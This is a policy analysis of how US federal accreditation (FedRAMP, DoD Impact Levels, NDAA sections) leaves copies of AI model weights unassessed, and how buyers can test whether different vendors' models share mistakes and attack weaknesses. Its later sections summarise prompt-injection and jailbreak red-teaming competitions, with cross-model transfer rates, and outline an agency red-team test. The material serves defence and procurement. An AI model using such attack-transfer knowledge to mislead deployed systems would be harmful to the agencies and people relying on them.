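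The rules also replaced the Low, Moderate and High levels with four classes. Class A is a temporary step for companies that already hold another recent security certification, and agencies should not normally rely on it for more than 12 months. According to ExecutiveGov, Class B (formerly Low) suits light or small-scale use, and Class C (formerly Moderate) suits common services that a whole agency might adopt. Class D (formerly High) gives the most assurance. FedRAMP (2026) requires an independent assessor to have examined a Class B, C or D service within the three months before the company applies. A 20x service at Class C needs at least two automated ways of checking each security indicator, and one at Class D needs four.

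A higher class means closer checking of whatever is inside the boundary. The rule for drawing the boundary is the same for Classes B, C and D, so a Class D certification does not necessarily cover more copies of a model's weights than a Class B one.

### Inheritance and the military's Impact Levels

Many AI products run on a cloud that FedRAMP has already certified, such as the government regions that Amazon and Microsoft operate. The AI company doesn't have to prove that the data centre has guards or that the cloud company vets its technicians. It inherits those protections and documents what it has added. The assessor of the AI product may therefore never inspect the building that holds the model's weights. This is sensible, because the cloud company's assessor has already inspected it, but the inherited protections cover only copies of the weights on that cloud, not any on the developer's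 own research machines.

DoD builds on FedRAMP with its own Impact Levels. The Defense Information Systems Agency reviews the cloud service and grants it a provisional authorization at one of four levels. The military office that will use the service then grants an ATO. The levels are numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6 because the department merged levels 1 and 3 into their neighbours.

| Level | Data | What it adds |
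|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public and other low-sensitivity unclassified information | Little beyond FedRAMP's Moderate requirements |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as personnel or health records | Extra DoD controls, and connections through gateways that the department monitors |
| IL5 | More sensitive controlled information and unclassified national security systems | Further controls, and separation from customers outside the federal government |
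| IL6 | Information up to Secret | Infrastructure on a classified network, and operators with security clearances |

The three model editions on GenAI.mil are at IL5. The separation at that level covers only the department's own environment, as does the classified network at IL6, so neither level protects copies of the same weights elsewhere.

### Following ChatGPT Enterprise through the process

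FedRAMP opened a fast track for AI services in August 2025 and made ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for large organisations, the first product on it. To qualify, a conversational AI service needed demand from at least five of the largest agencies or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers. It also had to be on sale through GSA, offer business features such as single sign-on, and be able to meet FedRAMP's 20x requirements within two months. FedRAMP (2025) offered qualifying providers extra help and let them apply outside the usual window, but they still had to meet the pilot's submission requirements.

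The criterion most relevant to the weights requires permission before information that a model learns by training on a customer's data can leave that customer's environment. It does not protect the weights that OpenAI had already trained on other data, which are what a thief would want.

OpenAI planned to complete a Low authorization by early November 2025, under pilot requirements that FedRAMP has since replaced. The table shows the same product at each step the 2026 rules set for a full certification at Class B or above.

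| Step | Who acts | What they examine | Where the weights come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit the product to the fast track | FedRAMP | Demand, business features, separation of customers' data | They don't |
| Draw the boundary | OpenAI | Which components handle agency data or could affect it | The copy that answers agencies' prompts goes inside, and OpenAI proposes where the others fall |
| Prepare the evidence | OpenAI | Accounts, network limits, change logs and other protections | Only copies inside the boundary, as files on protected servers |
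| Assess independently | An assessor that FedRAMP recognises | Whether the evidence is accurate | The same copies |
| Certify | FedRAMP | The complete package | The same copies |
| Grant the ATO | The agency | The package, the recommended settings and its own use of the service | Other copies only if the agency asks |
| Maintain the certification | OpenAI, with an annual independent assessment | Quarterly reports, significant changes and incidents | Changes and incidents inside the boundary |

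The people in the middle rows examine how well OpenAI protects the serving copy. But they treat the weights like any other important file, and neither the fast-track criteria nor the boundary rule calls for comparing them with another product's weights. An agency could read the whole package and still not know whether ChatGPT Enterprise shares its weights with the free version.

### What falls inside the boundary

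FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a company to include within the assessment boundary everything "likely to handle federal customer data" and everything likely to affect that data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. How much this covers depends on four definitions. FedRAMP (2026) defines federal customer data as material that an agency or its users supply to the service, so usage statistics are excluded. "Handle" covers any action taken with information, and "likely" means a reasonable degree of probability in the context. The components a company must consider include its staff and procedures as well as its machines and code.

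The copy of the weights that serves the agency is plainly inside, because it processes the agency's prompts.

It is less clear whether a training cluster, the group of machines on which a developer trains its models, falls within the accreditation's scope. If the developer keeps its promise not to train on agencies' prompts, the cluster handles no federal data and is in scope only if it is likely to affect that data. An intruder who tampered with a model during training could make it leak files or alter records once an agency gave it access to them, much as the SolarWinds intruders reached customers through a supplier's software. This risk is a good reason to include the cluster, and a stronger reason to include the systems that move a finished model into the government service.

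Theft is a weaker reason than tampering to include the cluster. The thief leaves the agency's model unchanged and still has to turn the copy into a working attack, so a developer could reasonably deny that theft makes the cluster "likely" to affect the data. Including the cluster because of tampering would still improve its defences against theft, since limits on who can log in make both harder. But some defences against tampering don't prevent theft. A thief only needs to read the model, and a developer can stop most researchers from changing it while still letting them read it.

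The research network, where staff run experiments on copies of the weights, will usually fall outside the accreditation because it handles no agency data and need not connect to the government service. That changes if an engineer can use one account to reach both.

Whether an accreditation covers the commercial copies of a model depends on the hosting. If agencies and companies share servers, those servers handle federal data and belong inside the accreditation boundary. If the government edition has its own servers, the public ones handle no federal data and will normally stay outside the boundary. An agency that insists on separate hosting therefore gets better protection for its files, but the accreditation covers a smaller share of the existing copies of the weights.

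FedRAMP excludes software that an agency installs and runs on its own systems, so it does not cover a model that a developer delivers this way. Only the agency's own assessment covers that copy.

A developer can leave its research network out of an assessment without exploiting a loophole. FedRAMP's *RFC-0005 Minimum Assessment Scope Standard*, an early draft, proposed that assessments exclude anything that neither handles federal information nor is likely to affect it. The final rules are also meant to keep boundaries narrow enough to avoid unnecessary review. For most cloud software, this saves effort with little downside. It works less well for a model because an attacker can still use a copy that never touches federal data to learn how to mislead the one that does.

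### Testing the claim of a blind spot

Suppose a developer sells a model through its own certified service, and a cloud company offers the same weights through another. A thief copies the weights from the developer's research network, which lies outside both certification boundaries. Both services still protect agencies' files as well as before, so both certifications remain accurate and neither changes. The developer might not have to report the theft under FedRAMP's rules, which cover incidents that affect agency data or are likely to. Yet an agency using either service now faces an attacker who can practice on a private copy of the model, a risk that neither certification reflects.

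If the thief had copied the weights from the developer's certified service, investigators would want to know how such a large file got past the network limits, and FedRAMP could demand corrective action. But only that service would face consequences. The cloud company's service would be equally exposed, and its record would not show it.

The present system's controls already address part of the problem. Rev5 draws them from SP 800-53, a catalogue published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Access controls limit who can open the model's weights. Integrity controls can detect an altered model by comparing its fingerprint with a recorded one. Supply chain controls make a company consider where its components come from, which can lead an assessor back to the model's developer. A company may also apply the protections it builds for certification to the rest of its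 network, because running two sets of login and monitoring systems is expensive.

Of these, access controls help most against theft, but the assessor checks them only inside the boundary. Integrity controls do not detect copying, because a copied file keeps the same fingerprint. Supply chain controls deal mainly with something harmful arriving from a supplier rather than with theft from one.

FedRAMP's rules on vulnerabilities may cover more. They define a vulnerability as any attribute of software or procedure that could help someone defeat a system's protections, and a model's tendency to follow planted instructions can qualify. Companies must judge whether an attacker who knew of a weakness could reach it and would be likely to do harm. A theft outside the boundary could therefore give a company reason to re-examine known weaknesses inside it, but this would not help with weaknesses that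 only the thief has found.

The rules also require a company to document outside components that handle federal data or are likely to affect it, and to explain why it uses them and how it reduces the risk. In November 2026 FedRAMP began listing these components in a new tab on each product's page in the Marketplace, its public catalogue, according to the FedRAMP (2026) change log. An overseer mapping model families could use the tab to find certified products that run on another company's model. FedRAMP recommends but does not require that agencies consider these components when they grant an ATO.

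### Remedies under way

NIST is writing control overlays for AI, which are versions of its security catalogue adapted to particular kinds of system. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* lists planned overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single-agent and multi-agent systems, and AI developers. The developer overlay matters most here because it could cover training clusters and research networks. It would also connect the catalogue to NIST's draft advice on managing the misuse of powerful models, which treats model theft as a separate risk.

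Progress has been slow. NIST had hoped to release a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it issued the *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026), a plan for the predictive overlay, and its project page that month listed the mapping for developers as "resources pending". The overlays will also be optional. NIST says organisations may use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like, so an overlay would bind a developer only if FedRAMP, an agency or a contract adopted it.

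Congress has gone further for the military. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires DoD to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and to impose it on contractors through procurement rules. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) lists theft as a risk and model weights as something to protect. It gives priority to the most capable systems, and the strictest requirements must offer protection similar to what national security systems receive.

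This wording reaches much further than FedRAMP's. It covers an AI system that the department acquires and "all associated components involved in the development and deployment lifecycle", wherever the contractor develops, stores or hosts them. That clearly includes a training cluster that holds the weights of a military edition, and arguably the public base model behind a fine-tuned edition, as a component used in developing it. It is less clear whether commercial copies of identical weights are covered. The law protects the weights rather than a particular server, which favours including the copies, but it also directs DoD to tailor its requirements narrowly to each contractor's work.

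The law set a June 2026 deadline for a status update to Congress but none for the framework itself. DoD must also weigh security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, contrast this requirement with a January strategy memo in which the defense secretary declared "speed wins", and they expect the department to lean towards speed. The law tells DoD to build the framework on existing programs, including its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks contractors' own networks. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reported that in September the Pentagon was studying contractors' comments on how to reform that certification program.

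Two other sections of the act bear on the problem less directly. Section 1512 required a department-wide AI security policy by mid-June 2026 and a report to the armed services committees by August 31. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the policy must address tampering, prompt injection, supply chain attacks and "model extraction", which usually means reconstructing a model from its answers. Section 1533 requires a standard method for assessing the department's AI models by June 2027, and assessments of its major systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that a major system must have at least 500 users a year, so a model that a small intelligence team relies on could go unassessed. The method must include FedRAMP's security requirements, and if it also adopts FedRAMP's boundary, it will leave out the same copies.

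Some military guidance on weights already exists. In April 2024 the National Security Agency, which is part of DoD, joined other agencies in advising organisations to harden the interfaces that give access to a model's weights and to store the weights in a tightly restricted zone. The advice was voluntary and addressed organisations that deploy models built by others, so it would help an agency or contractor protect its own copy. A bipartisan Senate bill would have the defense secretary write voluntary guidance for large AI contractors and add reporting requirements (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

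### A reviewer's checklist

Until a binding rule covers the other copies, a reviewer has to find out separately how well the developer protects them. FedRAMP lets a company add a supplement, clearly marked as uncertified, about components outside its boundary. A developer could use a single supplement to describe the security of its training and research networks to all agencies, so that each one wouldn't have to establish a demonstrable need.

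| Check | Where to look | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the certification cover the AI feature the agency will use, and is it full or pilot? | The list of certified services on the product's Marketplace page | Which weights the feature runs on |
| Does the model come from another company? | The page's third-party resources tab | The model's version, and whether other products share it |
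| Which copies of the weights are inside the boundary? | The package's description of components and information flows | How many copies exist elsewhere |
| Did the assessor examine the systems that put new weights into the service? | The assessment report | Whether someone could copy the weights before they reach those systems |
| Which protections does the service inherit? | The certification of the cloud underneath it | Protection for copies on any other cloud |
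| For military use, what does the Impact Level separate? | The provisional authorization and its conditions | Whether the same weights also serve the public |
| How does the developer protect copies outside the boundary? | A supplement, an independent report or the contract | Accuracy, unless an outsider has tested the protections |
| Does the contract include requirements under section 1513? | The contract's security clauses | Whether they reach commercial copies |
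| Does the ATO record which copies nobody has assessed? | The agency's own risk decision | How the agency would learn of a theft |

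## Checking whether models from different vendors fail together

A security accreditation covers one product and does not compare that product's model with another company's. An agency that buys from two vendors so that a theft or fault at one won't affect all its work therefore has to check for itself whether the two models share weaknesses.

### Independent and common-cause failure

Suppose an agency gives the same 1,000 letters to two models, and each misreads 100 of them. If the failures are independent, the second model would still misread about 10% of the 100 letters that the first got wrong, so both would fail on about 10. If both fail on 60 instead, they probably have a common-cause failure, in which one cause, such as an ambiguous form, makes several components fail together. A clerk who compared the two models' answers would catch about 90 of the first model's mistakes if the failures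 were independent, but might catch only 40 if both models failed on 60 letters.

The same arithmetic works for attacks, but mistakes and attacks need separate evidence. A shared mistake is an error both models make on ordinary material. A shared exploitable weakness lets an attacker use the same planted text against both. Evidence of shared mistakes doesn't establish shared weaknesses, though people often cite it as if it did, because two models could misread the same tax form and still respond differently to a planted instruction. Shared mistakes matter most to an agency that uses one model to check another, while shared exploitable weaknesses matter more after a theft.

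### What tests of ordinary software found

Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking the majority answer, a method called N-version programming. It works best if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reported the first rigorous test of whether they do. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of an anti-missile program from one specification, without discussing it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran it on a million more.

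Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two cases, eight programs failed. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, and most were subtle. For instance, more than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts.

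Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused them of making inaccurate statements. The original paper's conclusion was fairly modest, though. It covered one small program and left open the possibility that the method might still work with more versions than the theory of independence would require.

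In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. Five coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, wrote 69 programs, of which 48 passed the trial cases. Two or more failed together on 429 of the million test cases, against about 115 expected. Many of the programs had the same geometry mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

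Programs from different agents were only slightly less likely to fail together. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 55% of those from different agents failed on exactly the same cases, compared with 65% of those from the same agent. Taking a majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But none of the 11 Codex programs that passed the trial had any failures, so a buyer who happened to choose Codex would have done better than one who used majority voting.

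These experiments dealt with mistakes. Older evidence on weaknesses that attackers can use is more encouraging. *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2013) examined 2,270 security flaws published from 1994 to 2011 in 11 operating systems. Windows 2000 had 495 flaws and shared 265 of them with Windows 2003, which had 560. It shared only two with Red Hat Linux, which had 444. Of the 55 possible pairs of systems, 11 had no known flaw in common. That number rose to 21 when the machines ran no extra applications and attackers could reach them only over a network. The flaws that affected the most systems were mainly in networking code, and one of them affected six systems.

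The counts are approximate because the database sometimes omitted an affected system, which hides shared flaws, and because some shared flaws would have needed a different attack for each system. But these errors can't explain a gap as large as that between 265 and two, which supports Geer's side of the 2003 debate about mixing platforms. However, different programmers wrote most of the code for Windows and Linux separately, whereas AI developers train their models on much of the same public text. Their models could therefore be more alike than one would expect from separate companies.

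### How often different models make the same mistake

Sharing an algorithm can leave its users worse off even if nobody attacks it and it is better than the alternatives. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that each hire one candidate, in random order. Each firm can use its own staff's ranking of the candidates or a more accurate ranking available to both. If both use the shared ranking, the second firm takes the next name on the list, whereas its own staff would have provided a fresh judgment. Under certain conditions, each firm gains by using the shared ranking whatever the other does, but both end up with worse hires on average than if neither had used it. The proof does not establish how often this happens. It applies more directly to agencies competing for the same recruits than to agencies that each sort their own mail.

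In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measured whether systems that share components are more likely to fail the same people. They divided the rate at which every system failed the same person by the rate expected if the failures were independent. Systems trained on the same data generally had a higher ratio than systems trained on separate samples. Sharing a foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, gave mixed results. Image classifiers built on a shared model failed together less often than classifiers trained from scratch. Text classifiers failed together most when the shared model was left unchanged, but adjusting less than 0.1% of its weights reduced shared failures about as much as adjusting all of them. The number of weights two systems share is therefore a poor guide to how similar their failures will be.

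*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of language models' errors. When two of 71 models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. After allowing for accuracy, sharing a developer raised agreement by only about two percentage points in the first set and seven in the second.

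Later studies found much the same among frontier models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. The errors of frontier models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between two of Google's Gemini models. Between frontier models and open-weight ones it was 0.07. If n models have equally large errors that correlate at r, averaging their answers is worth this many independent models:

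n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Three models whose errors correlate at 0.42 provide about as much information as 1.6 independent models, and adding more models soon stops helping. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that the errors of small models correlated at 0.59, so even 30 estimates provided less information than two independent ones.

A vote among several models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time and often outvoted the models that were right.

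An average correlation can also understate how often every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 15 models in a frontier group failed together on about 3% of questions, far more than their average correlation predicted. The gap remained with only one model per company.

The measured correlation between two vendors' models can vary widely from one study to another. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between a Claude and a Gemini model across 62 tasks, while a group of other frontier models averaged 0.90. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which used older models and forecasting questions, found a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of Claude and Gemini. An agency therefore can't rely on a figure that was measured on work different from its own.

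Some apparent agreement comes from faulty tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models missed, and the models agreed on some of them because the questions were flawed. But faulty tests probably don't explain most of the correlation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found that removing suspect questions changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

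### Whether attacks carry over between vendors

Two large competitions provide better evidence about attacks. In the first, held in spring 2025, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that more than 60,000 attempts succeeded. The organisers then reran a selection of 4,700 successful attacks against 19 models. Many worked on models they had not been written for, including two that had not been in the competition. Some models were much easier to attack than others. Models from the same company had especially similar weaknesses, as the tests within model families would suggest.

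The second competition dealt only with prompt injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on these models and two others. How well an attack carried over depended heavily on which model it had first worked on:

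| Model the attack first worked on | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | Not a transfer | 44% to 81% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | More than 10% on every one |
| Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

A second vendor could thus help a great deal or hardly at all. If an agency uses Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, these rates suggest that most attacks that work on GPT-5 would fail on Opus 4.5, but many that work on Opus 4.5 would also work on GPT-5. An attacker may therefore gain the most by stealing the weights of the model that is hardest to mislead.

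These transfer rates are only a rough guide to what would happen if someone stole a model's weights. Only 44 of the attacks had succeeded against Opus 4.5, and participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which may have raised the rates. Participants also had no access to the commercial models' weights. An attack refined on stolen weights may fit that model so closely that it works less well on others, although a thief could try many attacks and keep those that transfer. Developers have also released newer models since then.

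The competition also shows why an agency can't use the mistakes models share to predict whether they share weaknesses to attack. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models share more mistakes, but Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between ability and resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a Chinese model, scored similarly on a difficult science test, yet attacks succeeded on Gemini nearly twice as often.

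### What could make vendors' models alike

Shared training data is the best-supported explanation for shared mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows mathematically when training models separately helps. If a rare kind of case is missing from the shared data, every model trained on that data may get it wrong, and only more data will help. Several companies' models could therefore all mishandle a type of benefit claim that rarely appears in public text. If the failure instead depends on chance during training, separate runs can produce models that fail on different cases.

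Similar training methods could explain some shared weaknesses. Developers all train their models to follow instructions, and prompt injection exploits that behaviour. One group of nearly identical attacks in the second competition worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that these attacks worked so widely because of something the models have in common, such as this training.

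Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, can make the two models more similar, as Angell and colleagues found with open-weight models. Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation contributes to the similarity among frontier models. Some products may be even more closely related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one sold by Writer, another AI company, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though they knew of no public connection between the two. The figure was 97% for two Meta models, one of which was based on the other.

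Vendors can also depend on the same cloud company or software library. If one cloud holds two vendors' weights, a single break-in could expose both, even if the models have nothing in common. A flaw in software that both vendors use to run their models could do the same. Comparing the models' answers would not reveal either problem, so the agency has to ask each vendor where it keeps copies of the weights and what software it uses to run them.

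### A test an agency can run

An agency can adapt Knight and Leveson's method to its own candidate models, measuring mistakes and attacks separately:

1. Set up each model as staff would use it, with the same documents, permissions and safeguards. Include two models from one vendor for comparison.
2. Collect at least 1,000 ordinary documents from the agency's work, and have two people agree on the correct result for each.
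3. Run every model on every document, and record which ones fail and whether they give the same wrong answer.
4. In an isolated copy of the system with invented records, have a security team prepare attacks on each model and try the successful ones on the others. Repeat this with the safeguards off.
5. Report transfer in each direction, because an attack may carry over from the first model to the second but not the other way.

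The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could help supply the attacks. It has the full data from the second competition, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes its work with Gray Swan, the company that ran both competitions. CAISI should also commission new attacks, because the organisers gave developers the attacks on their own models, and newer versions may resist those attacks in particular.

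To see how to read the results for ordinary documents, suppose that the first model fails on 100 of 2,000 documents, the second fails on 80, and both fail on 24. If the failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be:

100 × 80 ÷ 2,000 = 4

Both models get 24 documents wrong, six times the 4 expected if their errors were independent. Chance would typically move the count about two above or below 4, so it can't plausibly explain 24. Even so, the second model is right on 76 of the 100 documents that the first gets wrong, which makes it a useful check.

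The ratio of six is hard to compare with results for other pairs, because the highest possible ratio depends on how often each model fails. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) deals with this by dividing the excess of shared failures over chance by the largest excess possible. A simple version of that calculation gives (24 − 4) ÷ (80 − 4), or 26%. If the two models from one vendor score 70%, the models from different vendors fail together much less than those two do, though their failures are still not independent.

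Cases where models give the same wrong answer need a separate count, because a clerk who compares the answers will see no disagreement. Some of these matches happen by chance. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) estimates how many by repeatedly shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions.

| Result | How to read it |
|---|---|
| Few shared mistakes, and attacks rarely carry over | Each model is a useful check on the other, and a theft of one probably exposes the other less |
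| Many shared mistakes, but attacks rarely carry over | The models are poor checks on each other, but one may still resist attacks prepared on the other |
| Few shared mistakes, but attacks often carry over | The models are good checks in ordinary work, but a theft of either could expose both |
| Attacks carry over in only one direction | A theft of the first model could expose both, while a theft of the second would mainly expose the second |
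| Nearly all wrong answers match | The products may use the same base model, so ask both vendors |

If an agency finds no shared failures in 1,000 documents, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 shared failures a year for an agency that handles a million documents. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that testing can't establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need. The agency will also have to repeat the test when either vendor changes its model.

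The agency should treat the attack results with more caution, because a thief would choose the most effective text and could use the stolen weights to prepare it, while the agency's security team normally has only an ordinary customer's access. In a more realistic test, the vendor, or an assessor with access to one model's weights, would prepare attacks on that model and try them on the other. Without such a test, the agency should not assume that a low transfer rate would hold after a theft.

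## Deciding how many vendors to buy from

Even if tests show that two vendors' models rarely fail together, a government may do better to buy from only one of them. Each extra vendor is another company to vet and another set of model weights that someone could steal. But an extra vendor also gives agencies another vendor to use if the first one fails.

### The case for one vendor

A government that buys from one developer has one supply chain to examine. Its assessors can trace the weights from the training cluster to every server that holds a copy, and check them again the next year. With three developers, the same assessors have a third of the time for each and more new releases to test. They also need to test whether an attack on one model also works on another. The number of these tests grows faster than the number of vendors, because each pair of models must be tested in both directions.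 Two models need two tests, three need six and four need twelve.

A large customer can also ask more of a developer. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that governments use their purchases to reward AI companies for safety and security. An order covering every agency might persuade a developer to limit who can copy its models' weights, although the government's threat to leave is weak if it has no other supplier. The paper also warns that having many developers makes it harder to control access to powerful AI and to agree on safety practices.

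Buying from a single vendor lets the government choose the model that best resists attack. Judging by the prompt injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues described, an agency that switched from the most resistant model to the least resistant to add variety would face about 17 times as many successful attacks for the same number of attempts. In return, it would get some protection against a theft that might never happen.

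The introductory prices that made cost almost irrelevant in 2025 are ending. Anthropic extended its $1-per-user deal by only a month, to October 31, 2026 (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). OpenAI replaced its flat fee with a discount based on usage (Robles, 2026, *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*). Usage pricing makes it cheap to keep a second vendor in reserve, because an unused model incurs no usage charges. But the agency still has to pay staff to accredit the second model, connect it and retest it after each release.

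### The case for several

The best-known official argument for several vendors came from Under Secretary Emil Michael, who said in September 2026 that the Pentagon's sole reliance on one model had been a mistake, "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", as Vincent reported. He was worried about performance, and added that the models had different strengths depending on the mission.

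Michael has also made an argument about control. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes him as saying that the US military's rules and policies cannot be in one supplier's hands. Neither argument concerns theft, and this affects what a department buys. Giving every user access to every model helps a department keep up with the best model or get around a supplier's terms, but it is a poor way to limit the damage from a theft.

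Buying from more than one vendor can also give agencies bargaining power if a model's weights are stolen. CNAS warns that the government could lose some of its power to protect national security if one AI provider becomes too big to fail. Agencies might then keep using a model after its weights were stolen because they could not work without it. If they had an alternative, they could insist on an independent security review or stop using the model. Toh and Mullins see a wider dependence on the technology industry, which they trace to decades of privatisation in the military. Buying from three technology companies instead of one would not end that dependence.

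A substitute model can be useful even without a theft. In June 2026 the White House put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after Amazon reported a jailbreak. The controls covered all foreign nationals, and complying was so complicated that Anthropic temporarily withdrew both models, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). Customers that depended on either model immediately needed a replacement.

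There is a military precedent for requiring a second supplier. *AI in Government*, by the blogger prue (2025), points out that from the 1960s to the 1980s, DoD required that at least two factories be able to make each critical electronic component. That rule protected the supply of parts, but both factories would reproduce any flaw in a part's design. The closest equivalent for AI is buying one model through two cloud companies. If one cloud fails, the model stays available on the other, but a thief has one more place to steal it from. A second source limits the damage from a theft only if it supplies a different model.

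### The arithmetic for 24 agencies

Suppose that 24 agencies use AI and that each vendor has an independent 5% chance each year of having its model weights stolen. These figures are invented, since nobody knows the real probability. Assume for now that an attack prepared on one vendor's model never works on another's.

If all the agencies use one vendor, there is a 5% chance each year that a theft exposes all 24. The average number exposed annually is 24 × 0.05, or 1.2.

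Now suppose that three vendors serve eight agencies each. The chance of at least one theft rises to:

1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%

The average is still 1.2 agencies, because each of the three possible thefts would expose only eight (3 × 0.05 × 8), but the likelihood of each size of loss changes. There is a 13.5% chance that exactly eight agencies are exposed and a 0.7% chance that 16 are. All 24 are exposed only if thieves rob all three vendors in the same year, a 0.0125% chance, or one in 8,000.

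If every agency uses all three models, any one theft exposes all 24. That has a 14.3% chance, and the average rises to 3.4.

| Arrangement | Chance of any theft | Chance that all 24 are exposed | Average number exposed | Average harm, if it grows with the square of the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor for every agency | 5% | 5% | 1.2 | 28.8 |
| Three vendors, eight agencies each | 14.3% | 0.0125% | 1.2 | 10.6 |
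| All three vendors at every agency | 14.3% | 14.3% | 3.4 | 82.2 |

"Buying from three vendors" can therefore describe either the arrangement least likely to expose every agency or the one most likely to. The government's list of suppliers would be the same in both cases, so an overseer needs to know which agency uses which model to tell them apart.

The last column matters if harm grows faster than the number of agencies exposed, which could happen because agencies help one another. If a theft exposes eight, the other 16 can lend staff and check shared records, but if it exposes all 24, none can help and all need the same few specialists. If harm grows with the square of the number exposed, exposing 24 agencies is nine times as bad as exposing eight, rather than three times. Dividing the agencies among several vendors then cuts average harm by almost two thirds compared with using a single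 vendor.

Harm could also grow more slowly than the number of agencies exposed. An intelligence service that wants one set of records, and could get them from any of several agencies, may need to succeed only once. Using three vendors instead of one then makes matters worse, because the chance that at least one agency is exposed in a given year rises from 5% to 14.3%. Over ten years, the chance of at least one theft is 79% with three vendors and 40% with one.

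The row for all three vendors at every agency also depends on how each agency uses them. In that row, an agency counts as exposed if a thief has any of its models. If each model handles a fixed third of the agency's work, a theft affects only that third, and the average falls back to the equivalent of 1.2 whole agencies. The lower average doesn't hold if staff can open any document in any model, because an attacker can keep sending text until somebody opens it in the stolen one. An agency could instead run important documents through all three models and act only when two agree. If attacks developed on one model don't transfer to the others, an attacker would need to steal two models, which has a 0.7% chance.

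### Adding transfer between vendors

Attacks do carry over between vendors, so the model needs a term for transfer. Let t be the chance that an attack prepared on one vendor's stolen model works on another vendor's. An agency escapes only if its own vendor keeps its weights safe and no attack from the other two carries over. The average number exposed is:

24 × [1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.05t)²]

The formula gives the same result for one vendor as for three vendors with eight agencies each, because thieves can steal from the other two companies whether or not the government buys from them. Using three vendors still makes it less likely that all 24 agencies are exposed at once, but this advantage shrinks as t rises.

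| Transfer (t) | Average number exposed | All 24 exposed: one vendor | All 24 exposed: eight agencies each | Squared harm: one vendor | Squared harm: eight agencies each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2 | 5% | 0.0125% | 28.8 | 10.6 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 7.4% | 1.2% | 42.4 | 25.6 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 9.7% | 3.9% | 55.8 | 42.6 |
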